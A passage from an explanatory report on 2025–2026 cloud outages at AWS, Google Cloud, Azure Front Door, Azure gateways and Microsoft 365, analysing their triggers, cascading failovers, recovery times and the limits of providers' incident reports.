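The half-connected servers then caused connection errors in AWS's Network Load Balancers, starting at 5:30 a.m. A health-check system tests each machine behind these load balancers and takes it out of service if it doesn't respond. New servers without network settings yet failed the test and then passed it a little later, so machines repeatedly went out of service and came back. The extra work slowed the health checks themselves, which set off an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Applications without enough spare capacity had errors until engineers switched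 off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m.

This safety mechanism removed good machines because its information was wrong. It is still useful, because on most days a machine that fails its health check really is broken. AWS plans to keep it but limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Other products failed in ways that are hard to guess from the original fault:

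- Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, had trouble overnight and again from 7:04 a.m. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in.
- Some Redshift databases tried to replace their own machines because their credentials had expired. The replacements couldn't start, and AWS restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired the address.
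- AWS's support website moved to another region as planned. A subsystem that holds account data then gave it invalid answers, and it locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the website to bypass that subsystem if it failed to answer, but not if it answered wrongly.

AWS had limited the rate of requests for new servers to protect its systems. In the last part of the recovery, from 11:23 a.m. until 1:50 p.m., it gradually eased those limits.

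Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also promised to limit work according to the length of the waiting queue, and to test how the lease manager recovers. The recovery test seems the most useful in general, because companies test whether a system survives a fault more often than whether it can restart at full size with a backlog waiting. The race accounts for less than three of the outage's more than fourteen hours.

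### Earlier events in Northern Virginia

AWS lists five other major events in the same region since 2017:

| Date | Service | What started it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | S3 (file storage) | A mistyped maintenance command took too many servers offline |
| 25 November 2020 | Kinesis (data streams) | New servers pushed the existing ones past an operating-system limit |
| 7 December 2021 | Several | Automatic scaling set off a surge that congested AWS's internal network |
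| 13 June 2023 | Lambda (running code on demand) | A group of servers grew past a size it had never reached, exposing a defect |
| 30 July 2024 | Kinesis (data streams) | A new management system coped badly with a very large number of small streams |

The events of 2020, 2021 and 2023, like the 2015 DynamoDB failure, began with ordinary growth. Tests at a smaller scale won't reveal a fault that appears only above a certain size, and this region is large enough to reach many limits first. This explains at best part of why the region appears so often in AWS's list.

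### Google Cloud, June 2025: a policy with blank fields

Nearly every request to a Google Cloud service passes through Service Control, which checks that the sender has permission and hasn't exceeded its usage limit. Each region runs its own copy with its own database. But customers' limits apply worldwide, so Google copies changes to the limits into every region's database almost at once. On 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields reached all regions this way within seconds.

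To guard against faults, Google released the new checking code region by region and gave it an off switch, according to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a ticketing company's status page that reproduces Google's full report. But a gradual release can reveal faults only in code that runs, and the faulty part did not run until the policy arrived.

Google says the code lacked two safeguards. It did not handle missing values, so a blank field crashed the whole program instead of producing an error for one request. It also had no feature flag, a setting that lets a company turn on a new function for a few projects or regions at a time. Google normally starts with its own internal projects, and it says a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers. The off switch could stop the crashes only after they had begun everywhere.

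Google's engineers began working on the problem within 2 minutes of the first crashes, which came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and identified the cause within 10. The off switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40, and smaller regions began to recover. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, Service Control's many tasks restarted together and overloaded the policy database they all read from. Google had not programmed the tasks to wait for random and increasing intervals between attempts, a standard precaution against such surges. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the reads to databases elsewhere, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. As at AWS, the restart took longer than finding and removing the original fault.

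According to BTW Media's *One Policy, Every Region*, existing virtual machines and data streams largely kept working, but customers could not inspect, change, enlarge or repair them. The control and data planes were less cleanly separated than at AWS because some applications need authorisation for every request, so a control-plane fault looked like a complete failure to their users.

Measurements from outside Google support this. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes tests of the music service Spotify and the fitness service Fitbit. Many test requests to Spotify returned an error code meaning the sender lacked permission. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control had read the blank fields as a rule denying everyone permission. Fitbit returned errors in some places and worked in others. According to ThousandEyes,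 services failed at different times depending on how often they checked permissions.

The affected customers had little in common beyond their use of Google Cloud. Ventrata's customers had trouble with web checkouts and payments. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for other companies' websites, had problems with permissions between its services and Google's. Persona, which checks people's identities for other businesses, lost its verification service, according to its report *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025). A bank that relies on Persona could have been affected in the same way as the bank in the earlier fraud-check example.

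Customers also had trouble finding out what had happened. Google's public status page ran on infrastructure that the outage had taken down, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the notice at 11:46 a.m. and the peak of user reports on the tracking site Downdetector at about 11:30. Google's off switch had already been in place for about twenty minutes when the notice appeared. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so it failed along with the systems it monitored.

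Google promised to copy worldwide data in stages, with time between them to detect problems, and to keep its communication systems running when its cloud is down. It also wants Service Control to "fail open", which means letting requests through when a check breaks. This suits usage limits, where the worst result is that a customer uses too much for an hour, but doing the same for permissions could expose private data. Google's plan to separate Service Control's functions would presumably let it treat the two differently.

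### Azure Front Door: the first October incident

Microsoft's outage involved Azure Front Door, a network of more than 210 sites worldwide that receives visitors' requests for a website or app and passes them to the servers behind it. Front Door also stores copies of content close to visitors and blocks attacks. A site serves hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft puts many of its own products behind the network.

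Customers want changes to their settings to take effect quickly everywhere. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), written by three Microsoft managers, lists how quickly the company was sending out different kinds of change. New software took two to three weeks. Security data, such as lists of known attack patterns, took more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings reached the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, which the managers describe as normal for the industry. Both October incidents came through this fastest channel.

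On 7 October 2025, a defect in a new version of the control plane turned one customer's change into faulty metadata (the internal form of a customer's settings). An automatic protection system stopped the metadata from spreading. Two days later, engineers began cleaning up the stuck metadata by hand, which bypassed the protection system. The metadata reached a group of live sites and triggered a hidden bug that crashed their software.

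Boltrics' *Intermittent issues in Business Central and scanning* (2025), a software company's copy of Microsoft's preliminary review, gives peak failure rates of about 17% in Africa and 6% in Europe. Front Door moved traffic from the crashed sites to the healthy ones, which slowed under the extra load. Customers began to have trouble at 7:50 a.m. UTC, and availability recovered at 12:50 p.m. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a mirror of Microsoft's final review, shows that Microsoft first posted a notice on its public status page at 10:01 a.m., more than two hours after the trouble began.

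A second outage followed the same evening. That morning, during the first outage, Microsoft had successfully used scripts to move its management websites off Front Door. According to Modern Work Mindset's *Azure Front Door as Single Point of Failure* (2025), the scripts used an older version of an interface that had no field for one required value, and so deleted that value. When engineers moved the websites back, Front Door treated their servers as unhealthy and stopped sending them visitors. Microsoft took roughly two hours to fix the problem.

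### Azure Front Door: 29 October

Three weeks later, a customer's changes got past the protection system even though it was switched on. Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's final review from the status page of an affected company. The changes were valid and harmless on their own, but Microsoft was running two versions of its control plane, and a particular sequence of changes across them produced metadata that the software at the sites could not handle.

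The protection system sends each change through a series of stages and moves on only if the sites at the current stage report that they are healthy. At that time it waited about a minute at each stage. Sites loaded the new metadata without harm, but the software crashed about five minutes later, when it cleared the old settings from memory. Tiwari and colleagues trace the crash to a bug in how the program tracked which pieces of memory were still in use.

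The metadata passed every check. A customer made the change at 3:35 p.m. UTC, and most sites worldwide had it by 3:39. The first crashes began at 3:41. The protection system detected them and stopped all further changes at 3:43, but by 3:45 sites everywhere were failing. The rollout was staged, but the stages were shorter than the time the fault took to appear.

Because the rollout had appeared to succeed, the system had saved the new settings as the last known good configuration, the copy kept for undoing mistakes. Restoring that copy would therefore have brought back the fault. Microsoft decided not to restore an older copy because of concerns about stability. Its engineers instead removed the faulty entries from the latest copy by hand, starting at 5:10 p.m., and the corrected version was available to all the sites by 5:50.

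Recovery then took another six hours. The program that crashed, the master process, controls the processes that serve visitors on each machine, so its failure took the whole machine out of service. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up, *Azure Front Door*, that a machine can normally restart from a local store of prepared settings in about an hour. On 29 October a defect in the recovery process caused the machines to discard that store. They had to fetch and convert the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, including those with no visitors at the time, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft also returned traffic slowly so that the first sites to recover wouldn't be overloaded. The outage ended at 12:05 a.m. on 30 October, after nearly eight and a half hours.

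ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) supports the central part of this account with independent tests. In both Asia and the Americas, some locations failed while others nearby worked. On 9 October the failures had clustered in Europe and Africa. A power cut or a broken cable would normally affect everything in one place, so the scattered pattern suggested a fault in the settings that individual machines had loaded.

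A bank that ran its app in two Azure regions would not have been protected if visitors reached both regions through Front Door. Engineers moved Microsoft's own management website off Front Door at 5:26 p.m., but some sections, such as the marketplace, had no fallback and continued to fail. Customers also had trouble opening support requests online and by phone.

The outage reached shops, a bank, universities and transport. SiliconANGLE's *Azure outage takes multiple Microsoft services, customer websites offline* (2025) lists Starbucks, Costco and Capital One, and Boston University's *Microsoft 365 (Azure) Service Degraded* (2025) reports problems with the university's office software. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* mentions at least one airline, an airport and a telecoms company. Mintlify's *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), a weaker source because it is unsigned, lists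 Heathrow Airport, Alaska Airlines, Vodafone UK and the Scottish Parliament.

### The freeze and the redesign

Microsoft did not immediately let customers change their Front Door settings again. On 31 October Podlawski (2025), a customer writing on Microsoft's question forum, still couldn't make changes and asked how long the block would last. Microsoft began working through the queue of waiting changes on 2 November and lifted the last restrictions on 5 November.

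During the freeze, websites behind Front Door worked, but their owners could not use it to change how traffic reached them or tighten their firewall rules. Microsoft had in effect chosen a week without a control plane over the risk of another crash. That was probably the right choice, since the bug was still in place when the freeze began and nobody knew which other sequences of changes might trigger it. But it left customers who had done nothing wrong with fewer ways to respond to an attack that week.

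Microsoft then changed how settings reach the sites:

- **Checking.** Each machine now finishes all the work of loading new settings, including the parts that it used to postpone, before the rollout moves on. Microsoft expects to detect a fault of this kind within ten seconds.
- **A process to try settings first.** Every machine runs an extra process, which Microsoft calls Food Taster, that loads new settings before the others do and serves no visitors. If it crashes, the machine rejects the settings.
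- **Independence from the master process.** If the master process crashes, the processes that serve visitors carry on with their existing settings.
- **Recovery.** Machines keep their store of prepared settings after a crash and discard only the entries that fail a check. In March 2026 Microsoft was also changing them to load the busiest customers first, with the aim of a full recovery in under 10 minutes.

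The third change again adds static stability. Front Door's lack of it is striking because the idea was well known, although it is hard to add to a program that handles hundreds of thousands of customers.

Because Food Taster receives no visitors, it can catch settings that crash a program on loading, such as Google's blank fields, but not settings that load properly and fail only when a certain kind of request arrives. Those faults would still have to show up during the staged rollout.

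The other drawback is that changes spread more slowly. After the outage, a change took about 45 minutes to reach Microsoft's whole network. By March 2026 Microsoft had cut this to about 20 minutes, and it was aiming for 15 by the end of April. The delay gives Microsoft time to catch a bad setting, but it also holds up customers who are trying to block an attack or remove a page they published by mistake.

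Microsoft also runs drills. In January 2026, its engineers fed Food Taster a deliberately faulty configuration. The process crashed, and the system halted the update within about five seconds without affecting live traffic. In February, they simulated the complete loss of Front Door, and critical Azure services switched successfully to their alternatives. Microsoft is reporting on its own repairs, and it says the drills reproduce the failures it is defending against. The results are good evidence that a repeat of October would stay small, but weak evidence about new kinds of fault.

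The most fundamental change is to divide Front Door into small cells, so that one customer's settings can't affect everyone else. Tiwari and colleagues gave June 2026 as the target date. By December 2025, Microsoft had already moved the first group of its own critical services to a separate fleet that runs on day-old settings, which gives engineers a day to catch a bad change before it reaches those services. Microsoft tells customers with critical applications on Front Door to assume that global routing can become unavailable and to arrange another path, which they have to pay for and maintain themselves.

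### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, a smaller company whose network does much the same job as Front Door, has published accounts of similar faults. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which roughly doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare copies this file to its whole network every few minutes, and the larger version exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles customers' traffic. The software crashed instead of ignoring the excess. On 20 February 2026 an automated clean-up selected far more entries than it should have and withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own address ranges to Cloudflare's network. The first fault resembles Google's blank fields and the second resembles the deletion of DynamoDB's addresses, so both kinds of fault can also occur at companies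 smaller than the hyperscale providers.

### How far the reports can be trusted

A provider writes its own outage report, and outsiders can check only parts of it. ThousandEyes could confirm when and where Front Door failed, but could not confirm that the cause was a bug in counting memory.

Providers' early explanations of outages often change. On the day of Google's outage, a community manager's forum post, *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products* (matthewnichols, 2025), attributed it to an incorrect change to Google's API endpoints, the addresses where programs send their requests. Google's full report two days later gave a different and much more detailed explanation. Microsoft's account changed in a more important way. The Stack noted that the company first pointed to both a DNS error and an inadvertent configuration change. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*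 then quotes a preliminary review in which a software defect let the change "bypass safety validations". In the final review, the change went through the checks and passed them. The preliminary review suggests repairing the checks so that nothing can bypass them, but the final review means that the checks themselves were too quick. There is no sign that Microsoft was hiding anything, and a proper investigation sometimes leads to corrections, but a regulator who read only the preliminary review would have asked for the wrong repair.

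Even the final reports leave some causes unexplained. AWS doesn't explain why one Enactor was slow enough that night to make the race possible. Google doesn't explain how the blank fields got into the policy or why nothing rejected them on entry. Without these details, readers can't tell whether each fault was a rare accident or would have happened sooner or later.

An outage's reported duration depends on what is measured. ThousandEyes measured a little over two and a half hours of disruption at Google in June, while Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) shows that Google's status entry stayed open for 7 hours and 27 minutes. Both figures are correct. Microsoft's *Azure status history* includes a standing note that the times in a review cover the whole incident, not any individual customer's experience. A customer whose own systems took longer to recover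 would record a later end than the provider does.

The reports also give little information about scale. AWS's account of the October 2025 event mentions increased error rates but gives no percentages, although its summary of the 2015 event did. The 2025 account also doesn't name the affected customers or give their number. Providers don't publish customers' losses and probably don't know them, since a provider can count failed requests but can't tell a missed payment from a retried one.

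Finally, the providers publish reports on only some of their faults. AWS commits to a public summary when an event has broad and significant impact, such as the failure of a significant percentage of control-plane requests or a total loss of power. Smaller events don't qualify, and neither do faults that a safeguard stopped. Microsoft's protection system caught the bad metadata on 7 October, and outsiders know about this only because the clean-up two days later caused an outage. Without a count of the bad changes that safeguards stop, nobody outside the companies can work out how often the safeguards fail.

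## Power, load and failover faults in the providers' own reports

The outages of 2025 began with bad settings or addresses that software copied too widely. Four outages in 2026 began more narrowly, with a broken cable in London, drone strikes in the Gulf, a batch of delayed updates and a group of overloaded servers. In each case the provider had a boundary that should have contained the problem. These boundaries were availability zones in the London and Gulf outages, and staged updates and partitions between groups of servers in Microsoft's two outages.

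### Google Cloud London, October 2026: a cable fault

At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October 2026, an underground cable outside one of Google's London data centres failed. The building normally draws electricity from two separate feeds. If both fail, batteries can power it for about five minutes, and diesel generators should start within that time.

According to Google Cloud's final report, *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), the generators never received the command to start. Engineers had found problems during a test on 14 October and had opened feed B's circuit breaker to repair them. The building was therefore running on feed A alone when feed A failed. Feed B's voltage sensors were on the utility company's side of the open breaker, where the cable was still live, so the controllers registered a healthy supply that could not reach the building.

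The building had a main controller and a spare. Both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so a common-mode failure disabled both.

Staff tried to move the building to another supply remotely, but the controllers blocked the command because of the live reading on feed B. Staff then began switching to a standby utility connection, but the batteries ran out at 7:00, before the switch was complete. Electricity returned to the site at 7:54 and to the computer halls at 8:20.

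Google puts the outage at 6 hours and 8 minutes, from 7:00 a.m. to 1:08 p.m., several times as long as the power cut. Many storage devices had lost power without shutting down properly, and engineers held other services back until they had confirmed that the storage was sound. They let customers' traffic back in gradually from 11:45 a.m. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, which appeared before Google's report, gives about eight hours. That roughly matches the time until Google closed the incident at 3:03 p.m., while Google's figure ends when 99.5% of virtual servers were working. The last few databases came back at about 7 p.m.

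### Why two healthy zones did not contain it

No other building lost power, so the physical separation between zones worked, but Google lists 40 products that had trouble in the London region. Customers who kept a virtual server only in the failed zone lost it, which was expected because Google had never promised otherwise. Google admits that some customers with work in the other two zones also had trouble, and it gives two main reasons.

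One was a surge in demand from 7:09, when customers' programs and Google's own systems began moving work to the two healthy zones, which ran short of capacity. Some customers who had prepared a failover correctly still couldn't complete it, because the zones had no room or the storage behind their servers had not switched over. Engineers adjusted the scheduling to favour customers who had reserved capacity in advance. A bank with nine servers already running across three zones would have needed much less new capacity than one that planned to order replacements.

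The other reason was that control planes serving the whole region depended on components in the failed zone. They kept sending requests there and waiting for them to time out, which delayed work unrelated to that zone. The delays eased only after engineers routed requests away from the failed zone.

Google's products differed in how well they coped:

| Product | Protection against losing a zone | What happened |
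|---|---|---|
| Bigtable (database), with copies in several zones | Automatic failover | Worked as designed |
| Dataflow (data processing) | New jobs start in other zones | New batch jobs moved within about a minute, though a few new jobs still went to the failed zone |
| Cloud SQL (database), high-availability version | Automatic failover | Worked, except where the disks behind a database had failed to switch |
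| AlloyDB (database), regional version | Automatic failover | The signal to switch came up to 95 minutes late |
| BigQuery (data analysis) | Each customer belongs to a zone | Some customers in healthy zones had 1% errors because a protective limit covered too many people |
| Apigee X (management of programming interfaces) | Three copies of its data in three zones | Two of the three copies were in the failed zone, and errors lasted 7 hours and 19 minutes |

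Apigee X needs two of its three copies, a quorum, to agree before it can answer. A scheduling mistake had put two copies in the same zone, which went unnoticed while all the zones were healthy. Regional Persistent Disk, storage that Google copies between zones, has software that detects the loss of a zone. The parts of this zone failed in an unusual order, so the software did not detect a zone failure. Google is adding signals to detect such cases, while trying not to make the software worse at spotting ordinary failures.

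These faults then spread from product to product. Looker, Google's business-reporting tool, runs on Google's container service and on Cloud SQL. About 45% of its installations stopped responding. Engineers restarted part of the software and cut this to 15% within two hours, but trouble in the container service pushed it back up to 35%. The cascade stayed within one region and followed a power failure that affected only one building.

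Customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, according to ITPro. Some customers of HSBC and the Lloyds group's banks couldn't log in. The outage also stopped the video system that courts in England and Wales use for remote hearings, and ITPro says it probably affected the parcel firms DPD and Royal Mail, the retailer Screwfix and the property site Rightmove. Neither Google nor ITPro explains which part of Revolut's system failed. Revolut may have kept something essential in a single zone, or it may have spread its work correctly and still been affected by one of Google's faults. Each would need a different remedy. The UK's financial authorities have asked Google for more information.

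Scott Dawson, head of the payments company DECTA's UK business, said in ITPro's article that a bank's backup supplier may run on the same Google infrastructure as its main supplier, possibly without the bank knowing.

Other failures at Google suggest that the physical separation of zones works well. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that in July 2022 several redundant cooling systems failed at once in a data centre in a different London zone. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop led to a failure in one zone in the Netherlands. That event lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, but Google Cloud (2026) lists only three products for it. The number of customers a power or cooling fault reaches probably depends more on how many other services rely on the failed zone than on how long the fault lasts.

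Google's customers again had to wait for an explanation. The company opened its status entry at 9:35 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the zone lost power, although its monitoring had alerted engineers at 7:04. Google has promised to turn such alerts into public notices automatically.

### AWS in the Gulf, March 2026: drone strikes

Google's zones lost power one at a time. In March 2026, AWS lost two zones of a region together.

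At about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time on 1 March, during Iranian attacks on the United Arab Emirates, objects struck an AWS data centre and started a fire, according to an initial AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power to the building and its generators. A day later, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) says AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

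Drone strikes took out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes this as an unprecedented loss that defeated the standard plan of spreading work over several zones. More than 109 AWS services failed or ran badly there, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026), and customers spent days moving their work elsewhere. In Bahrain, one zone was impaired.

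AWS warned that the physical damage would slow recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. The trade publication Capacity reported that Amazon was helping customers move to other regions but had not confirmed whether its buildings were directly damaged that time. On 24 March the status dashboard still showed services there as disrupted, but w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) notes that AWS had last updated the entry on 3 March, so it is poor evidence of how much was still broken.

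AWS's availability zones did little to protect customers in the UAE. AWS keeps the zones in a region within about 100 kilometres of each other, a distance that drones can easily cover. Separate power and cooling don't help if an attack destroys the buildings. An emergency can also take away a working backup, as it did when the fire service shut off the generators.

Preparing for the loss of two zones is also much more expensive than preparing for the loss of one. The bank's nine servers allow for the loss of one zone. To survive the loss of any two, it would need six in each zone, or 18, three times what it needs on a normal day. If a database needs a quorum and keeps one copy in each of three zones, losing two zones leaves a single copy, which can't form a majority however many servers it has. Apigee X lost its quorum in London because of a placement mistake, but in the UAE even a correct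 placement would have left one copy out of three.

Customers who could run in another region were better placed, but the nearest one, Bahrain, was under attack in the same war. A customer could have kept working in Bahrain's unaffected zones, though with fewer zones to fall back on if another strike hit. The UAE has only one AWS region, so moving also meant taking data out of the country, which some banks and public bodies may not be allowed to do.

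This is one case, and perhaps a mild one. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute considers it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale provider. It isn't clear that Iran was aiming at AWS, as 3DTested's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* also notes. An attacker who set out to stop one region would presumably try to hit all of its zones. Customers who need protection from war or sabotage should therefore treat a whole region, and perhaps its neighbours, as a single site.

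The reports describe disruption only in the two Gulf regions. A similar attack in Northern Virginia could reach further, because that region holds the control planes for AWS's identity and DNS services.

### Azure's network gateways, 30 September 2026: delayed updates

A provider can also use its own maintenance to undo, by mistake, the safeguards that keep two copies from failing together. Microsoft did this on 30 September 2026 with Azure's network gateways, the machines that connect customers' networks to its cloud. One type, ExpressRoute, connects a company's own buildings to Azure over a private line.

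Microsoft normally updates ExpressRoute gateways a few at a time. Each customer's gateway runs as at least two instances. Microsoft updates one, checks that it is healthy and then updates the next, so the connection should never drop. Before the outage, Microsoft had paused operating-system updates for a group of gateways. When the pause expired, many updates began within a short time.

An updated gateway restarts and requests its settings from the regional control plane. According to Microsoft, these requests surged when an earlier performance change was making each one slower to process. The control plane became overloaded despite its limits on incoming requests. The problem spread from region to region with the updates and reached 33 regions.

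Customers' existing connections could have survived this, since most of the failures affected only management tasks such as changing a firewall. But for some ExpressRoute customers, the health check marked a restarted instance as healthy before it had its routes, the instructions for where to send traffic. The update then moved on to the second instance, which also restarted and couldn't get its routes. With neither instance working, those customers lost the connection between their offices and Azure.

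After about 30 minutes of failed requests, each affected gateway loaded the last known good configuration stored on its own disk, and the connection came back without help from Microsoft's staff. This is the most encouraging detail in the four outages. The gateways' copies were only slightly out of date, whereas in October 2025 Front Door's last known good copy was useless because it contained the faulty settings.

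The half-hour wait is harder to justify, because a company cut off from its own servers would usually be better off with a route that is probably correct than with none. Microsoft may have had good reason to prefer fresh routes, since old ones can send traffic to the wrong place. It does not list a shorter wait among its repairs.

The rest of the outage took much longer. Customer impact began at 8:30 p.m. UTC, and Microsoft paused the updates at 9:45. Shifting traffic elsewhere helped only briefly, and engineers couldn't add capacity because of limits in other Azure services that the control plane needed. At 11:55 they traced the slow processing to the earlier change. They reversed it in one region at 1:15 a.m., checked the result and had reversed it everywhere by 2:15.

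Microsoft told customers that they could have done nothing to avoid the outage. A company with gateways in two Azure regions might have lost both, since the updates resumed in many regions during the same evening. Microsoft planned to have a process for restarting paused updates in stages by the end of October 2026. Its target dates were March 2027 for a stricter health check and June 2027 for better protection against overload.

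### Microsoft 365, November 2026: a bug that needed a crowd

Six weeks later, on 12 November 2026, another set of Microsoft gateways caused a much larger outage. These gateways accept users' connections to Microsoft 365, the company's package of office services, and pass them to the right service, such as Outlook email, Teams chat and meetings, or shared files. Most users of Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook's business email, lost access to their mailboxes.

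Microsoft had introduced the defect itself, in a fix written specifically for these gateways. It began installing the fix in July 2026 and extended it to all of them over several weeks. The defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months.

The defect involved locks, which let only one task at a time change a shared record. Under certain kinds of load, many tasks queued for the same lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. Machines with more processor cores run more tasks at once, so they failed first. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said the company's load tests had mostly used older machines with fewer cores. Testing on weaker machines is usually a cautious choice, but they were less vulnerable to this defect.

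Three conditions then coincided:

- **Teams traffic.** Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, and many services can move between them. At 1:07 a.m. UTC on 12 November, an automatic system moved Teams from the alternative gateways to the primary ones, which also served Exchange Online. Microsoft describes such moves as routine.
- **Missing capacity.** About 14% of the primary gateways' capacity was offline.
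- **Peak hours.** At 4:20 p.m. UTC, when the outage began, North American use was close to its daily peak.

Microsoft changed its account of the missing 14%. The preliminary version blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Microsoft replaced it with a final report on 20 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), which draws on the final report, describes planned maintenance. The difference matters because a company can choose when to do maintenance. In January 2026, Microsoft had attributed an outage of more than nine hours to high load while maintenance had reduced capacity in North America, as CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage Is Resolved* reported. "A perfect storm" is therefore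 a generous description, since two of the conditions, high load and maintenance, had already caused an outage together ten months earlier.

When a gateway stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its connections to healthy ones. The added load triggered the same defect in those gateways, and the system then moved their connections too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure to North America, while reports based on the preliminary version apply it to all primary gateways.

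To stop such a chain, Microsoft divides the gateways into thousands of capacity units, grouped by region, so that a failure in one group should not reach the next (Mynavi News, *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは*, 2026). On 12 November a separate fault disabled this containment, and the traffic system sent connections to healthy servers around the world. Press accounts of Microsoft's report don't explain what that fault was. This is a serious gap, because the outage would probably have stayed regional if the partitions had worked.

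### Why the restarted servers failed again

Microsoft's engineers first thought traffic was unusually heavy. At 7:20 p.m. UTC, three hours into the outage, they concluded that traffic had not risen and too many servers were missing. Cutting traffic is a sensible response to either problem, but only the second diagnosis would lead engineers to look for what is wrong with the servers.

Restarting the servers helped only briefly. Users' programs were waiting to reconnect, and outside mail servers kept resending undelivered messages, as Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* describes. Each restarted server met this backlog at once and, because it still contained the defect, stopped responding again. The overload had become metastable, as in the database and retry examples from Huang and colleagues. Here, though, the defect also had to be fixed, because reducing the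 load alone would have left the servers vulnerable the next time traffic was high.

Microsoft's usual methods for undoing a change work best on recent ones, and this one was more than three months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They took the servers out of service in groups, restarted them to clear the failure, installed the update, restarted them again and let traffic back in. The first part of the capacity received the repair at 7:20 a.m. UTC on 13 November, and the outage ended at 4:10 p.m., 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Microsoft extended how long Exchange keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours, and it found no business email permanently lost.

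The second gateway system protected some users. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps switched to it, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online could not switch. Keeping two systems with different designs protects well against a bug in one of them, but only for services that can run on both. Teams could also switch the other way, and it had moved onto the vulnerable gateways 15 hours before the outage.

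Many services depended on email in ways that weren't obvious. A sheriff's office in Colorado asked people to post bail in person because its online payments relied on notifications sent through Outlook. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that hundreds of hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community health services in Britain had problems. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer, were disrupted. Courts in Singapore and the Philippines, Japanese civil servants and some British police forces also lost services. The Indian airlines IndiGo and Akasa Air had trouble with email support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for connecting to Microsoft 365 also returned errors. Estimates put the cost in the billions of dollars.

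### The four outages compared

| Outage | Trigger | Intended boundary | Did it hold? | Time to recovery | Sectors hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Zones | No in the UAE, where two of three failed. In Bahrain one zone was impaired | No end time given; customers spent days moving | Thousands of business customers, with no breakdown by sector |
| Azure gateways, 30 September 2026 | Delayed updates resumed together | Staged updates and paired gateways | No, but stored settings restored connections | About 30 minutes for an affected ExpressRoute gateway; 5 h 45 min overall | Customers of Azure networking in 33 regions, with no breakdown by sector |
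| Google London, 20 October 2026 | Cable fault, and generators that did not start | Zones | Yes for electricity, only partly for software | 6 h 8 min for most customers | Banking, courts, parcels, retail, property |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | Old defect under high load | Regional partitions and a second gateway system | Partitions failed. The second system protected Teams but not Exchange | 23 h 50 min | Health, courts, police, government, airlines |

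### Failover as a path of spread

Moving work away from a failed machine is usually the right response, and Dataflow and Bigtable did it successfully in London on the same morning that other products struggled. But moving work spreads a failure when the machines that receive it have too little spare capacity or contain the same defect. London's healthy zones were short of capacity. Microsoft's gateways had both problems and no working partition to stop the transfer.

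After an initial loss of capacity, a small further loss can overload all the remaining servers. Suppose that 100 servers share the traffic equally and that a server stops responding once its load goes more than 25% above normal. With 14 servers offline, each of the remaining 86 carries 16% more than usual, which is within the limit. If seven more fail, the other 79 each carry about 27% more than normal, so they fail too. Lamanna was probably right that losing 14% of capacity did no harm by itself, but the loss used up most of the margin.

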